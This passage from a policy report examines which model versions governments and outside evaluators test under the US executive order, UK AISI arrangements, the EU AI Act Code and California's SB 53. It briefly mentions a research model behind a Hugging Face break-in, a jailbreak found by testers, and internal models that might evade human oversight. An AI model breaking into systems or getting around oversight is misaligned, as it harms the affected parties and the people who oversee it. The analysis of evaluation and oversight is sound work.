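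Under the order, the 30-day window ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. Press reports have misdescribed it; Forlini, for example, presented it as a period before public release. For M, the window would run from day 0 to day 30, and the public launch would come a month later. The government therefore gets access earlier than Forlini's description implies, but the version it tests may differ more from the one the public gets.

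Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that allowed three days would still be within the order's wording. The full 30 days would be just enough for the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard suggests for assessing a substantially new system.

A more serious gap is that a developer can ask whether M is covered while M is still training, and M may cross the threshold later. Suppose the NSA tests M in week 12 of a 20-week run and decides that it is not covered. If M crosses the threshold in week 18, the developer has no 30-day review to offer unless someone asks the NSA to look again, because the access window applies only to covered models. The order has no rule about when to request another look. It also defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements are broader and concern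 national security risks in general.

### A framework that nobody has published

The framework might fill some of these gaps, but the public can't read it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies had completed it by the deadline. On August 4, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia met in Washington to review what Forlini called the current draft, so the framework may not have been quite finished. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had finalised the framework in August but still hadn't released it. The White House doesn't appear to have published it since.

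Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. The exact threshold might also be sensitive. But the White House could publish which version a developer should submit, and when to submit a later one, without revealing any questions.

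The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss risks if major developers don't take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Participating developers may also face more probing questions about their training data and their own test results, which could discourage some from joining.

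However, the government has shown that it can act without this framework. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. The controls effectively took the models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. This gives developers a strong reason to volunteer for the framework, which is meant to identify problems earlier.

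The White House published a separate accord on September 29, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). These measures could help ensure that a company tests properly, but they don't replace a rule about which version the government receives. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord, and the five companies in CAISI's announcements don't include Meta or Nvidia.

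### A checkpoint handed over 30 days before partner access

Suppose M's developer uses the full window. On day 0, the developer gives the government a checkpoint with the safeguards removed. Testers run 200 hacking tasks on it and report on day 25. Meanwhile, the developer continues reinforcement learning until day 20, then adds refusal training and filters. Partners get M on day 30.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the checkpoint scores 42%. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the checkpoint's true success rate could be as high as 49%. If the developer's earlier models gained up to 6 points in their last month of training, the version that partners get could reach 55%. The government can conclude that the checkpoint probably fell short of the threshold, but not that the partners' version will.

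A score of 30% would support a much stronger conclusion. The top of the margin would be about 36%, and 6 points of growth would bring it to 42%. That leaves 8 points for anything the testers failed to elicit. If the developer trained M for another month before the public launch and allowed another 6 points for growth, only 2 would remain.

With a score of 30%, the result bears on these claims:

| Claim | Does the result support it? |
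|---|---|
| The day-0 checkpoint was below the cyber threshold | Yes, if the testers made a serious effort to bring out its abilities |
| The version partners get on day 30 is below it | Yes, if further growth and missed ability together come to less than 14 points |
| The version the public gets on day 60 is below it | Only with an allowance for every change since day 0, including new tools |
| M's refusals and filters work | No, because the tested version had none |
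| M can't help with biological weapons | No, because the tests covered hacking |
| The government approved M's release | No, because the process creates no licence |

If the checkpoint scored 60% instead, the whole margin would be above the threshold. The NSA could designate M immediately, and the developer would have reason to tighten security around the weights before finishing the run. The designation would probably still be right on day 30, since a few more weeks of training seldom make a model much worse at hacking.

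The developer could check its 6-point allowance by sending the testers the final weights on day 20 and asking them to repeat the automated tasks, which might take a few days. Freezing M on day 0 would also work, but the developer would lose a month of training, and few companies would agree to that voluntarily.

### Access for the UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and companies give it access voluntarily. By autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had given it models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The institute uses experts in attacking machine-learning systems to look for weaknesses that the companies can then fix. NIST (2025) credits the institute's joint work with CAISI for security improvements at both companies.

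Knowing how a filter works makes it easier to bypass, so these tests are harsher than an ordinary attacker's first attempt. If well-informed testers fail to break a safeguard, that is better evidence that it works than a failure by someone without that knowledge. If they succeed, an outsider might still need much longer to find the same method.

The versions tested have varied. UK AISI had only an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, it evaluated Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but the British government's statement about the test did not identify the version or its safeguards.

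Access has also depended on the US government. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, to approved partners only, and UK AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed this, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

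The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That reason is plausible for a model that can find unknown software flaws, since every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The official's account is consistent with UK AISI's early access to Astra, because the US may have finished its own review first.

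UK AISI found its GPT-5.5 jailbreak early enough for OpenAI to change the safeguards. If UK AISI has to wait until a 30-day US review ends, partners may already be using the model when UK testing starts. It would then test a version closer to the final one, but the company would have less time to act on the results before the public launch. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an earlier agreement between the two governments to test models jointly and share access to them.

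The US has reportedly dropped the request. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed the report at the time. Even if the report is right, the change lets companies share models again but doesn't require them to.

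### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the White House has more influence over it. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked companies to withhold their models from Britain. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

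In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026). The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Closer ties to the White House could help the centre report a dangerous result to someone with the power to act on it. They also make it easier for officials who want a quick launch, or want to punish a company, to influence what the centre tests and how it describes the results. No public evidence shows that this has happened. But because the centre has stopped publishing its research, outsiders learn which versions it tested largely from the companies' reports.

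## What laws and codes say must be tested

Under voluntary agreements and Executive Order 14409, companies have a lot of say over which version of a model the government receives. A law can remove that choice only if it defines "model" clearly. The European Union's rules go furthest. They cover a model from the start of pretraining and require companies to give evaluators a version with few safeguards. California's law mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

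### When a model comes under the EU rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the companies that develop roughly the most capable models and place them on the EU market. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to break their safeguards, and reduce any serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, according to its *General FAQ*.

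The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for many language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose M has 300 billion parameters and its developer plans to pretrain it on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining would then take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out that M will exceed the threshold. Since companies are supposed to make this estimate before pretraining starts, the Commission may hear about M before there is anything to test.

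Later training counts towards the total too. The developer has to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the computation used to generate private training data, even data it threw away. It can leave out the computation used for evaluations.

The guidelines treat everything the developer makes from one large pretraining run as the same model. This includes the base model, checkpoints, the helpful-only version and later updates. The duty to assess the model's risks therefore starts with pretraining and continues through every update.

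If another company distills M by training a small model on M's answers, it doesn't have to count the computation that went into M. The small model could have much of M's skill and still fall far below 10^25 FLOP. It would then be classed as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it.

The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The guidelines suggest that the rules still covered that model if it shared a pretraining run with a released one, because it would then count as a version of the released model. If it had its own pretraining run, the rules may not have covered it. However, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, such as use in processes essential for providing a product to others.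 A model that writes much of the code behind a company's products might qualify.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Models that reached the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

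### Duties across a model's life

Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other adequate way that it complies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

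Under the chapter's glossary, a company that has to assess the risks of "the model" must generally assess all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use. A developer that tested only M's release candidate would therefore leave out versions it has to assess.

The chapter requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests throughout its life. Companies run the lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points". They can define these by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, computation per answer, or the tools the model can use. M's developer might choose the start of reinforcement learning, the day staff get access, and the day M gets a command line. A worrying result should lead to more thorough testing.

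The Code sets no maximum gap between trigger points. The company has to justify its choices in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. This flexibility is sensible because fixed compute intervals fit reinforcement learning badly, but it means a company can keep a weak schedule unless the AI Office is willing to challenge it.

The full assessment has to include a safety margin for capability gains after the test, poor elicitation, and safeguards that people get around. The allowances for later gains and poor elicitation correspond to G and E in the buffer condition S + G + E < T. The Code gives no figures for these allowances, but the company has to explain its margin to the AI Office.

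A company that follows the Code may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This applies to a half-trained checkpoint as well as a finished product. The company makes this judgement itself, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve a release. The company normally submits its report on the model by launch day, but the AI Office can let it submit the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one first.

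### What evaluators must be given

The company's own testers and outside evaluators must both have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

Because of the words "if it exists", a company that never builds a helpful-only version doesn't have to provide one. Other parts of the European Commission's Code partly make up for this. Testers must have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a score. Their elicitation must also match what relevant attackers could do, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the methods. M's developer could hardly meet these requirements with a version that refused half the virology questions.

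A company must normally have outside evaluators assess a model before release. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After release, the company must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning if available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

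The report to the AI Office has to describe the versions on the market and compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited. This is close to the pair of results that Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to publish, though the public may get only a summary. The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which could reveal that a low score came from refusals.

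### Updated models and similar models

A company has to update its report when something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish a new full assessment before customers get the changed model. It can reuse any earlier results that are still appropriate.

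This rule could cover even the small update that let M run commands on a cloud computer, because that update added a tool. The company still has to decide whether the change is serious enough. Even if it decides the change isn't, it has to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

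A model qualifies for that label, one risk at a time, if it meets three conditions when compared with a "safe reference model":

1. The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
2. It scores no higher on relevant short benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards is likely to materially increase the risk.

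The label means a company no longer needs outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give researchers the version with the fewest safeguards. This seems reasonable for a smaller, cheaper copy of M that scores lower on everything.

The allowance for minor gains is riskier when a company uses it repeatedly, because small updates can add up. Each version could qualify by comparison with the one before it, then become the reference for the next once it has its own assessment and report. The Code requires a margin for measurement error, and the AI Office could object, but the Code doesn't require companies to compare each version with the last one that outsiders tested.

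### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. After pretraining, M would be below the threshold, with 2.7 × 10^25 operations. If its developer then used three times as much computation for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.08 × 10^26, and M would become a frontier model under the law partway through post-training.

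SB 53 doesn't tell developers which version to test, or how. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" and manage catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a detailed safety framework and follow it. Smaller developers that reach the compute threshold only have to publish a basic report on each model. A company could therefore test only a release candidate that refuses most questions and still comply, as long as it described this honestly and hadn't promised more in its framework.

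California's law requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". Large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat the same update differently.

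The requirements partly cover internal use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". This would clearly include a model that every engineer uses, but it might not include a research model in a test environment, such as the one that caused the Hugging Face incident.

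| Question | EU rules and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 operations |
| Does the developer's later fine-tuning count towards the total? | Yes | Yes |
| What must happen before release? | A full risk assessment | A published report, which must be out by the time of release |
| When does a change require more? | When it seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable | When the developer considers the model "substantially modified" |
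| Is internal use covered? | Yes, for a model that is or will be on the market | Yes, if a large developer uses the model extensively |
| Must evaluators get a version with few safeguards? | Yes, if one exists | No |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company tested the version it said it would, which readers of a published report usually can't. The laws resemble California's but may treat fine-tuning, modified models and internal use differently.

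### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says it still manages the most serious risks through its Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

Some of its wording is looser than the Code's:

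| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests | Companies run them at set trigger points throughout a model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |
| Six-month report on the most capable models | Due unless the model's abilities, behaviour and access have not changed, or another exception applies | OpenAI decides whether to update; no update if capabilities have not "materially" changed |
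| Outside evaluators | Required, with limited exceptions | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Models covered | The whole life of the model, including development | Models released outside the company, and some internal ones that might get around human oversight |

If OpenAI gave an existing model a new tool, the exception to the six-month report would no longer apply under the Code, because the model's access would have changed. The exception might still apply under OpenAI's wording if OpenAI thought the model's capabilities had not changed.

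These differences don't prove that OpenAI breaks the Code. The published document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office, and the company's practice may be stricter. The Preparedness Framework, for example, calls for tests on a variant that almost never refuses. The published summary doesn't mention such a variant, so someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn which version OpenAI tests.

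OpenAI also disagrees with the Code's approach to harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns. The Code requires every signatory to assess this risk, partly through model evaluations. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand, and says its approach is still exploratory. This view is reasonable because the harm depends on how many people a campaign reaches, which a test of a single model can't show. But monitoring after release can't inform the decision to release. Tests of a helpful-only version, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, can at least show whether a model could run a campaign by itself.

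### Proposals to test at other stages

Some American proposals would bring the government in earlier. None was law in early December 2026.

The MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator would need test results for a version very close to the one released, and a rule for updates. Without that rule, a company could get approval for M and then give it access to a command line a week later.

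The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could examine checkpoints and models intended for staff use without waiting for a company to send them a version, which would help them assess models that are never meant for release. They would still need access to helpful-only versions and enough computing power to run their own tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November 2026 for the government to have the power to block risky training. As with OpenAI's safety cases for training, the regulator's decision would depend partly on a forecast of what the next stage of training would add. Most of the evidence for that forecast would have to come from the company.

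### A small company and a dangerous fine-tune

Suppose M's developer publishes its weights. A company with ten employees downloads them, trains M on 300 million tokens of virology text and sells the result as a laboratory assistant. The new version is much better than M at helping people make dangerous viruses. Who had to test the new version?

In the EU, the small company probably didn't become a provider by modifying M. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. By the formula above, the small company would have to train M on about 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. It used 300 million, or 0.006% of that amount. But the amount of extra training is a poor guide to how dangerous the modified model is.

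A small but dangerous fine-tune could arguably still count, because the guidelines' underlying principle is that a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only "indicative". The European Commission's FAQ describes the figure more strictly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. A company that read the FAQ after making such a fine-tune would reasonably conclude that it didn't have to do anything. The Commission might still try to designate the new version as a systemic risk, but probably only after someone had noticed the danger.

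M's original developer has a much clearer duty. The guidelines set the one-third rule partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of many smaller ones. Under the Code, the developer's elicitation has to match what relevant attackers could do, and its safeguards have to withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how it releases the model. The developer should therefore have run something like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before publishing M's weights. It wouldn't have to test the small company's product itself, but it would have to consider any serious incident it learned of involving the product.

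There are exceptions to this. If M reached the EU market before August 2, 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to comply. If the developer clearly excluded the EU when it released M, a company that then builds M into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider, however little training it added. The ten-person company could then be responsible for evaluating all of M, probably without the staff or records to do it.

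In California, the small company has no duty to test or report, because the law's duties fall on frontier developers, companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The modified M may still be a frontier model, since its total computation includes the original training, but that doesn't make the small company a frontier developer. New York's revenue threshold and Illinois's focus on large developers would also exclude the company. M's original developer has to publish a report on the version it releases, but SB 53 doesn't require it to find out what fine-tuning could add.

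California's legislators acknowledged this gap in a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), which states that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

A law could require anyone who fine-tunes a powerful model on high-risk biology or hacking data to run a short set of tests before selling it. That would catch a careless company building a laboratory assistant without burdening the thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for customer service or accounting. It would do little to stop someone who wants a weapon, since that person wouldn't report the training or run the tests. The best time to test for that risk is before the original developer publishes the weights.
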